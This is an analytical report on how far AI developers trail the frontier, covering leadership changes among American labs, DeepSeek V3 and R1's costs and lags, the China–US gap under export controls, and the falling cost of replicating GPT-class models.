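| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 months |
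| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | o1-mini | 6.8 months |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 months |

xAI may even have led for a month. When Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, it was 0.6 points behind o3-pro in the current data. In Epoch AI's earlier table it was 0.7 points ahead of the ordinary o3. All of these margins are well inside the uncertainty, so nobody can say whether OpenAI or xAI had the best released model in the 29 days before GPT-5. Grok 3's lag is less certain than the table suggests. It was two months when xAI announced the model, but 3.7 months on 9 April, the release date that Epoch AI now uses.

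Grok 4.20 was also about three months behind when it came out in February 2026. But xAI had released nothing better than Grok 4 in the previous seven months, and its lag had grown to ten months before Grok 4.20 came out. When Grok 4.6 came out in August, xAI was six months behind.

Meta fell much further behind. Llama 3.1 405B was only a month behind the frontier, but Llama 4 was almost seven months behind, and Meta released nothing better for a year. By the day before Muse Spark came out, the frontier had been ahead of Meta's best model for almost 19 months.

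Muse Spark recovered most of that, though less than it first seemed. In Epoch AI's May data, it scored 155.1 points, which put its lag at two months, but the score was later revised down to 152.6. On the revised figures, publishing its weights would hardly have shortened the open-weight lag, because Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days later with nearly the same score.

By late October, Meta and xAI had newer models that beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on at least one benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, which tests office-type work, Artificial Analysis gives 1,659 points to Meta's Muse Wonder, 1,638 to xAI's Grok 4.7 and 1,609 to Carbon. Carbon was well ahead of most models on science and reasoning, so this result doesn't show that either company had matched Google overall.

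### Short leads and a stable group

One reading of this history is that leads are short and easily lost. Since February 2024, the typical spell in first place has lasted about 11 weeks. Of the records set since GPT-4's, o3's went unmatched by the other two companies the longest, at seven months, and most were matched much sooner.

Although the lead has changed hands often, the three developers have not shared it evenly. OpenAI lost first place five times between 2024 and the summer of 2026 and regained it within about 12 weeks each time. Its long spells in first place, which lasted 200, 216 and 180 days, have not become clearly shorter. A company that needed the best model but could buy from only one developer would have done well to choose OpenAI throughout, although with Anthropic it would rarely have been more than a few months behind.

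Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led, which supports the view that newcomers have little chance, but the lags support it less. In the summer of 2026, Google was about as far behind as xAI and Meta, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than any model Google had released. Google then returned to the top group with Argon, so a six-month lag at xAI or Meta doesn't show that they can't compete.

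The list would also include a fourth company, xAI, if Grok 4 had scored one point more. A better test is how far each company has fallen behind between its releases. Since mid-2024, OpenAI has never been more than about three months behind, and Anthropic and Google never more than about eight. xAI's lag reached ten months just before it released Grok 4.20, and Meta's reached almost 19 just before it released Muse Spark. This supports the idea of a stable group, but the difference between Google and xAI is small.

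## DeepSeek V3 and R1 as a test of the estimates

None of the companies that have held first place is Chinese, and most estimates from 2024 put China at least a year behind:

- In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the American leaders.
- In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years.
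- In November 2024 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, American ones included, about a year behind closed ones.
- In January 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest Chinese training runs were 16 months behind in compute, and that the gap was growing.

For 2023, the best evidence is how long GPT-4 went unmatched. OpenAI released it that March, and DeepSeek-V2 matched it 14 months later.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is an ordinary language model. R1 is the same model trained further to reason at length before answering.

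### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China under the American export rules. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at fixing real software, solving 51 per cent of the tasks to V3's 42 per cent.

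DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of training:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek points out. It also leaves out salaries and buying the chips.

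Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (January 2025), by Ege Erdil, found no evidence of this. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which at the reported hours means the chips ran at only about 23 per cent of their peak speed. If anything, the run used a lot of chip-hours for its size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is similar to DeepSeek's figure.

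The $5.6 million figure is misleading only when people compare it with an American company's whole budget. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a late January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

DeepSeek's total spending is much harder to estimate. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for between 10 and 23 per cent of R&D compute spending. If V3's run accounted for a similar share, the R&D compute behind it cost about $25 million to $58 million. But SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, which Amodei values at roughly $1 billion. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost almost $900 million a year. The estimates differ partly because a company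 can use its chips for other things, such as serving customers. Amodei was also not certain that the 50,000 figure was right.

### R1's lag, from zero to eight months

DeepSeek compared R1 with two of OpenAI's reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | o1-mini | o1 (December version) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 64 | 79 | 80 |
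| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42 | 49 | 49 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 33 | 62 | 53 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 7 | 47 | 30 |

Erdil counted 11 test results reported for both R1 and o1, and o1 did better on six. Two of those six report the same programming contest in different ways, so if the contest is counted once, each model did better on five tests. But DeepSeek chose the tests, and Erdil thought o1 was probably still somewhat better overall.

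R1's lag depends on which OpenAI model one starts from and how one decides that R1 had matched it:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Arena votes on 24 January 2025, adjusted for writing style | none, R1 shared first place |
| From the o1 version of 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| From o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 130 days, or 4.3 months |
| From o1-preview to the updated R1 of May 2025, on SemiAnalysis's tests | 8.5 months |

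The most reasonable single estimate is 130 days, which Raschka's figures also give. Counting from the December version assumes that R1 had fully matched it, and the results on science, code editing and factual recall make that doubtful.

All four counts use public models. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out, so its internal lead was larger. DeepSeek had unreleased models too. It used one from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so it must have had a working reasoning model by December, at most three and a half months after o1-preview.

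V3's lag is even less certain. It was about three and a half months on the ECI and 9.8 months on the index used by *How far behind is open-source AI?*, though the longer figure is probably an artefact.

### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei judged V3's performance to be close to that of American models seven to ten months older. This gap is longer than the ECI's figure partly because Amodei counted from when the companies trained their models. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. Counting from Sonnet's release in June would give only six months.

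The essay's main argument is that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". It has three steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024.
2. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost.
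3. Together, these make V3 about eight times cheaper than Sonnet on the normal trend.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's fivefold saving was smaller than the trend predicts. But this result depends on the assumed rate of progress. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated 1.68-fold a year, and the fourfold rate is a guess at how much faster progress had become. At the old rate, the expected saving would be about threefold, and V3 would look unusually cheap. The twofold allowance for quality is also Amodei's judgement, and on the ECI no closed model clearly outscored V3 until OpenAI's reasoning models.

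Amodei also had an interest in the conclusion, as the head of a competitor and a supporter of tighter export controls. But the claim that V3 was not a break with the past fits the independent analysis by Erdil, who estimated that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency.

### A tenth of the compute

Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. On compute alone, this tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 17 months. The lag would have been 7 to 10 months if DeepSeek's algorithms had been as good as OpenAI's, or 11 to 13 months if they were six months behind, as Erdil estimated.

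R1's lag was 4.3 months. The formula gives that result only if DeepSeek's methods were 2.5 to 4 times as efficient as OpenAI's, which contradicts Erdil's estimate.

Part of the mismatch may come from the compute estimate for o1. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, whose compute it had inferred from test scores, and that the reasoning stage used little extra compute. If o1's true compute is a third of the estimate, the expected lag falls from 11–13 months to seven or eight, which is still longer than the observed lag.

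More importantly, the tenfold ratio mostly compares V3's pretraining compute with GPT-4o's and hardly includes reasoning training. Reasoning training brought the largest gains of that period but used so little compute that the totals barely changed. A lag calculated from those totals therefore could not predict how soon DeepSeek would make the same improvement.

### Why R1 came so soon

DeepSeek used a simple method to train its model to reason. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks them, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

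An experimental version called R1-Zero learned in this way without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16 to 78 per cent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several thousand cleaned-up examples to make the reasoning readable, then trained the model further.

The training took very little computing power. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, both on 512 chips, for a total of less than 12 days. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported a total cost of $294,000, which DeepSeek first disclosed in the version of the paper that Nature published later in 2025. Erdil had estimated about $1 million. Neither figure includes the cost of V3, and the method would have worked much less well without that model.

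Amodei's explanation was that reasoning training was still at the start of its scaling curve, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies with a strong base model could therefore catch up at once. OpenAI had also shown that the approach worked, so competitors knew it was worth trying. Within months of o1, several other laboratories had reasoning models.

Good engineering gave DeepSeek a strong base model to start from. Training V3 took one-eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, on slower chips, and V3 performed at least as well, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, does much of its arithmetic at low precision and compresses the data it keeps in memory while generating text. But Llama took an unusually large amount of compute to train, so this comparison cannot show that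 DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek had also published some of these techniques months earlier, and American companies were free to use them.

OpenAI's outputs may also have helped. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the disclosure does not separate text DeepSeek collected itself from text in existing public datasets.

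Copied answers are unlikely to be the main reason for R1's reasoning ability. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not its full reasoning, so DeepSeek had little to copy directly. R1-Zero also improved by learning from attempts that a program had checked. Still, DeepSeek thinks that the reasoning in V3's pretraining data helped the model produce plausible attempts, and some of that text may have come from OpenAI's models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much this shortened the lag, but cheap reasoning training on an efficient base model is enough to explain most of the reduction.

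### DeepSeek after R1

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, its May update and a newer model, V3.1. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software and cybersecurity. CAISI later published the scores in per cent:

| Test | R1 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 27 | 37 | 67 | 66 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 17 | 40 | 47 | 74 |
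| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25 | 55 | 67 | 63 |
| GPQA (science) | 73 | 79 | 79 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58 | 78 | 67 | 92 |

V3.1 came out in August 2025, three months after Claude Opus 4. It was still behind Opus 4 in software and cybersecurity, so it lagged by more than three months in those fields. It was level with Opus 4 in science and ahead in mathematics, but the comparison does not show how long it lagged in either subject, because other American models may have reached the same scores before Opus 4 did.

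R1 shows the same weakness. It solved 49 per cent of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks in DeepSeek's own test but only 25 per cent in CAISI's. DeepSeek used software that led the model through a fixed procedure, whereas CAISI had it work as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools and had received little reinforcement learning on software tasks. The January comparison with o1 was therefore weak evidence about agent work, which became much more important over the following year.

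CAISI also questioned DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, finding that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Erdil attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin, so the 27-fold difference in price is not good evidence that R1 was 27 times as efficient.

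DeepSeek fell further behind during the rest of 2025. On the ECI, V3 had been about three and a half months behind at release, but V3.2 was seven and a half months behind in December 2025. DeepSeek also lost its lead within China. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November, though only modestly better than V3.1.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek regained first place in China with V4 Pro in spring 2026. V4 Pro has the shortest lag of any record-setting open-weight model on the index that gave V3 the longest, though CAISI puts V4 Pro much further behind than the index does.

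### Which estimates held up

The estimates of two or three years were too long. The two-year estimate was probably already too long in the spring of 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months. By January 2025, even the longest measurements for V3 and R1 were under ten months.

Epoch AI's one-year estimate for open-weight models described the past reasonably well, since it relied heavily on the long wait for a match to GPT-4, but it was about three times too long as a prediction of the next wait. The estimated 16-month gap in training compute may have been accurate, and R1 is not evidence against it. However, the assumption that ability would lag by about as much did not hold.

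Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months has held up better than the others. It overstated R1's lag in reasoning, but it is close to V3.2's lag on the ECI a year later and to CAISI's 2026 finding that American models tended to lead by roughly eight months. His forecast that few companies would be able to keep producing good reasoning models has been less accurate. DeepSeek fell back in 2025, as the forecast implied, but Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all went on to release strong reasoning models.

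## How far Chinese developers trail American ones

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was no longer clearly the strongest developer in China, so its models alone could not show how far the country was behind. Epoch AI compares the best model from any Chinese developer with the best from any American one. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

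Epoch AI averages the daily lag on the ECI and counts scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Epoch AI does not name the model behind the shortest lag, but it may be DeepSeek-R1, which came out 4.3 months after o1-preview.

The early lags are probably underestimates. The scores start in January 2023, so a lag measured that summer could not exceed a few months, however weak the Chinese models were.

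When Epoch AI made this estimate, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, more than nine months later. By the usual backward-looking count, however, Kimi K2.5 was only 5.7 months behind, because it surpassed o3 by enough to almost match GPT-5.

The closest thing to an update is Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The May estimate also uses a more lenient rule for a match, so Chinese developers did not necessarily gain three months. Under the stricter rule, the lag was six months.

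### CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

In CAISI's tests from November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking's lag varied with the kind of task. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, on difficult science questions (84 per cent to 79) and mathematics. But Opus 4 did better at fixing software (67 per cent to 56) and on both hacking tests, so Kimi was more than five and a half months behind at work that takes many steps.

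By the following summer, CAISI put the overall lag of the best Chinese model it had tested at about six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

Six months looks like an improvement on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had put eight months behind in the spring. Yet the two Chinese models scored almost the same on most of the tests that both took:

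| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 42% | 61% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 75% | 87% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three mathematics competitions, averaged | 96% | 97% | 97% |

GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in cybersecurity. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro also gave a fifth of the weight to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro did badly, and the results for GLM-5.2 include no such test. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore be due to the change of tests.

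Of the nine capability tests CAISI gave GLM-5.2, only PortBench, CAISI's own program-rewriting test, is not public. The overall six-month lag is therefore based mostly on public tests, but CAISI's answer to Z.ai's claim about coding depends on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old at the time. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored far below even Opus 4.6, which scored 60 per cent, but on the public SWE-Bench Verified it was only four points below Opus 4.6. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking did not use PortBench.

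### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to DW, it shook financial markets, as DeepSeek's success had done 18 months earlier.

Kimi K3's first scores were very good. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers voting on Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for designing web pages. K3 tied with the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking.

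Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, said that China had caught up. He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought the gap could narrow to "weeks".

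scaling01 disputed this within days. Moonshot's list contained 12 vision tests and 12 tests of agent work, but no serious mathematics, no cybersecurity and nothing on very long texts. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. And in cybersecurity it scored 32 per cent against an average of 76 for the top American models, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.

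Estimates of Kimi K3's lag at launch differed by a factor of about three:

| Scale | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, July | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index, December | Raschka | 3.1 months to the release of the weights, about 2.8 to the announcement |
| Preliminary ECI, July | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, September | Epoch AI's scores | 4.4 months |

The later measurements support the sceptics. The ECI lag hardly changed as more results came in, while Artificial Analysis' newer scale gave about twice the lag of its older one. Agent work and short coding problems, which are Kimi's strengths, made up 58 per cent of the weight on the older Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 also fell quickly in Artificial Analysis' ranking, from third to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), after new releases from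 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

Fedasiuk's claim had some basis in web design and a few other kinds of coding, but not in general ability.

scaling01 also forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had used since 7 April 2026 and which had an estimated ECI of 161. The trend for Chinese models as a group pointed to March 2027, a wait of 11 months, and Moonshot's own trend to late December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 162 in October, which seems to beat both forecasts. But Epoch AI's scores had drifted upwards in the meantime. Claude Fable 5, which is about as good as Mythos Preview, scored 160 in July and more than 162 on the later data. Moonshot was therefore probably still just short of Mythos Preview's level after six and a half months.

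### October to December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with published scores on both scales, launched 52 days behind on the Progress Index and six months behind on the ECI. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistakes the 93 days that had passed by 3 December for the time Moonshot took to catch up.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that the company claimed to rival Anthropic and OpenAI but did not publish the weights. If independent tests confirm the claim, Qwen4-Max will shorten the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag. The claim alone is not enough to measure the lag, because it doesn't identify which American model first reached the same level.

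In late November, headlines put the lag at up to nine months, including that of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The number is a conditional forecast, probably from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article summarising that report, DeepSeek researchers discussed the gap internally in October. They estimated it at about three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if Chinese developers lost all access to American models' outputs. Their estimate of the current lag deserves some weight because they didn't make it for publicity.

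A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month, so a lag of three to six months in October could not reach nine before January 2027. If no Chinese developer improves on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag will reach nine months on 23 January 2027 on the ECI and on 1 June on the Progress Index. A nine-month lag in January would therefore mean only that no Chinese developer had released a better model for three months.

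### Chips and export controls

The United States already barred sales of the most powerful chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for such rentals. It covers clusters equivalent to about 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

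Moonshot is especially exposed. Parekh says the company got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and that this was vital for training Kimi K3. It has since cancelled a $150 million deal for newer chips in Indonesia.

SemiAnalysis found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China despite the older controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the new rule by training models in China and serving customers from foreign data centres.

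Training in China requires either those chips or Chinese ones. Alibaba calls its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but quantity is a bigger problem than performance. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power this year as Huawei's.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how the American advantage in total computing capacity could change under two scenarios, one where Washington strictly enforces its controls and one where it lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. The last column below converts each ratio into a lag using the effective-compute formula, assuming equally good algorithms and fiftyfold yearly growth in effective compute.

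| Scenario | American advantage | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls, starting point | 6 times | 5.5 months |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 times | 7.6 months |
| Strict controls, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17 times | 8.7 months |
| Strict controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5 times | 4.9 months |
| Renting allowed, 2027 | 7 times | 6.0 months |
| Renting allowed, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 times | 4.9 months |
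| Renting allowed, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 times | 3.4 months |

Doubling the American advantage adds only about two months to China's lag, because followers can make up much of the difference with newer algorithms. The effect would be larger if Chinese algorithms also fell behind. These conversions are rough, since a country's total capacity also serves customers, and a similar calculation overestimated the lag for DeepSeek-R1. Still, they suggest that tighter chip controls alone are unlikely to put China years behind.

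### Efficiency and access to American models

Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips by using them efficiently. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts the Chinese developers' leaner approach with American laboratories' heavy use of Nvidia chips.

That argument fits DeepSeek V3 better than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which may be almost twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8 has. The Opus figure, around 1.5 trillion, is an estimate by scaling01 based on a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor. Kimi K3 also needs more reasoning to get comparable results. Moonshot priced it at roughly $12 per million tokens, close to Anthropic's mid-range models.

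Distillation is another way to save computing power, and American companies have been making it harder since September 2026. That month, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese researchers told The Information that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

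These defences have already delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and The News International reports that the chip rule could push its release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

It is unclear how much distillation has shortened the lag. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro more than a month after the crackdown began, but it could have collected training data earlier. The DeepSeek researchers' forecast implies that losing access would add three to six months to the lag. That is more than the two months implied by a doubling of the American compute advantage, though both numbers are guesses.

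### When the lag could widen or narrow

The lag is most likely to widen in 2027. The strongest evidence is Rhodium Group's estimate that strict controls would double the American compute advantage to 12 times that year. Models already in training could still come out on time, so the effect would probably appear from the spring onwards. Moonshot's exposure to the controls matters because the other Chinese developers with published scores are well behind it. Artificial Analysis gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on the current Intelligence Index, while Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, puts GLM-5.3 roughly in the low 30s. Unless Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba claims, a delay at Moonshot would delay progress at the Chinese frontier.

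Enforcement may be weaker than that scenario assumes. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict controls and a deal with China, partly because Washington fears retaliation.

Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 but only 52 days, on the Progress Index, to match Claude Fable 5.1. The percentage gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's scores also shrank during 2026. But the ECI lag was still six months in October, so most of the narrowing supported by reliable evidence happened before 2025.

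Extending these trends gives contradictory forecasts. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. Neither projection accounts for the November rule.

A lasting reduction in the gap is more plausible towards 2030, when Chinese factories could be producing many more AI chips. The most favourable figure for China is a threefold American advantage in compute, which requires both strong domestic production and continued access to rented American chips. Chinese companies do not expect chip supplies to improve soon. Tencent has delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

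## The falling cost of reproducing a frontier model

A developer usually pays far less to match an existing level of ability than the first developer paid to reach it. The best-documented case is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Ben Cottier traced its imitators in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study that is also the main evidence on lags from 2020 to 2022.

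### The models that matched GPT-3

By September 2022, Cottier had found 12 other models of GPT-3's type and approximate scale. The table leaves out one of them, Google's LaMDA-PT, which was probably weaker than GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | closed |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | closed |
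| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | closed |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | closed |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | closed |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | closed |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | closed |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | closed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | for approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | open to anyone |
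| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University (China) | August 2022 | on application |

Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind finished it in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but kept it secret for another year. The seven-month gap understates the internal lag because it runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing its paper by four months, which would make the internal lag at least 11 months.

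After GPT-3, customers waited about 14 months for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a comparable model from another company. Researchers waited 23 months for the weights of OPT-175B, which scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average, close enough for Cottier to count the two as equal. Anyone could download BLOOM after 25 months. But in mid-November 2022 Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3, so by that strict standard the open-weight lag was more than 29 months.

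The Chinese lag is harder to date. Yuan 1.0 was probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, but Cottier inferred this from its training compute, not from test results. Ten months later, GLM-130B beat GPT-3 on several English tests that GLM-130B's developers had chosen.

### Why a follower pays less

Meta built OPT-175B specifically to replicate GPT-3, so it is fair to compare the two projects' costs. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT. With experiments and failed runs included, the totals are $49 million and $6 million. The estimates for GPT-3 are uncertain by a factor of about three either way.

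Cheaper computing explains most of the difference. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chip, while Meta used the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient and later cost about the same to rent.

Better algorithms soon cut the cost again. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in March 2022 that developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of training text. By its formula, a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3, which has 175 billion, with a third of the compute. Meta's project came too early to use this finding.

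Followers also know that the model can be built. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, staff and data to build a GPT-3. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that scaling up language models would be so useful, and without OpenAI's papers anyone else would have needed about six months to get there. The training details helped much less, since publishing all the settings saves a copier only about 8 per cent of the compute.

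Today a follower can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of the leader's model. Cottier did not find distillation among the ways GPT-3's abilities spread.

### The cost of reaching a fixed level

The table gives the cost of the final training run for three levels of ability. Several of the later models are better than the one they are compared with, so a model that only matched the earlier one would cost less than the table shows.

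| Level | Date | Model or project | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | OpenAI's original | $43,000 |
| GPT-2 | mid-2024 | llm.c | $672 |
| GPT-2 | January 2026 | nanochat | $73 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI's original | $12 million |
| GPT-3 | May 2022 | OPT-175B | $1.7 million |
| GPT-3 | 2022 | MosaicML's training recipe | about $0.5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's original | up to $100 million |
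| GPT-4 | December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | $5.6 million |
| GPT-4 | April 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | about $1 million |

The GPT-2 figures come from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who has reproduced the model repeatedly as a public project. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers the 2024 attempt, and Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy on the latest one. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

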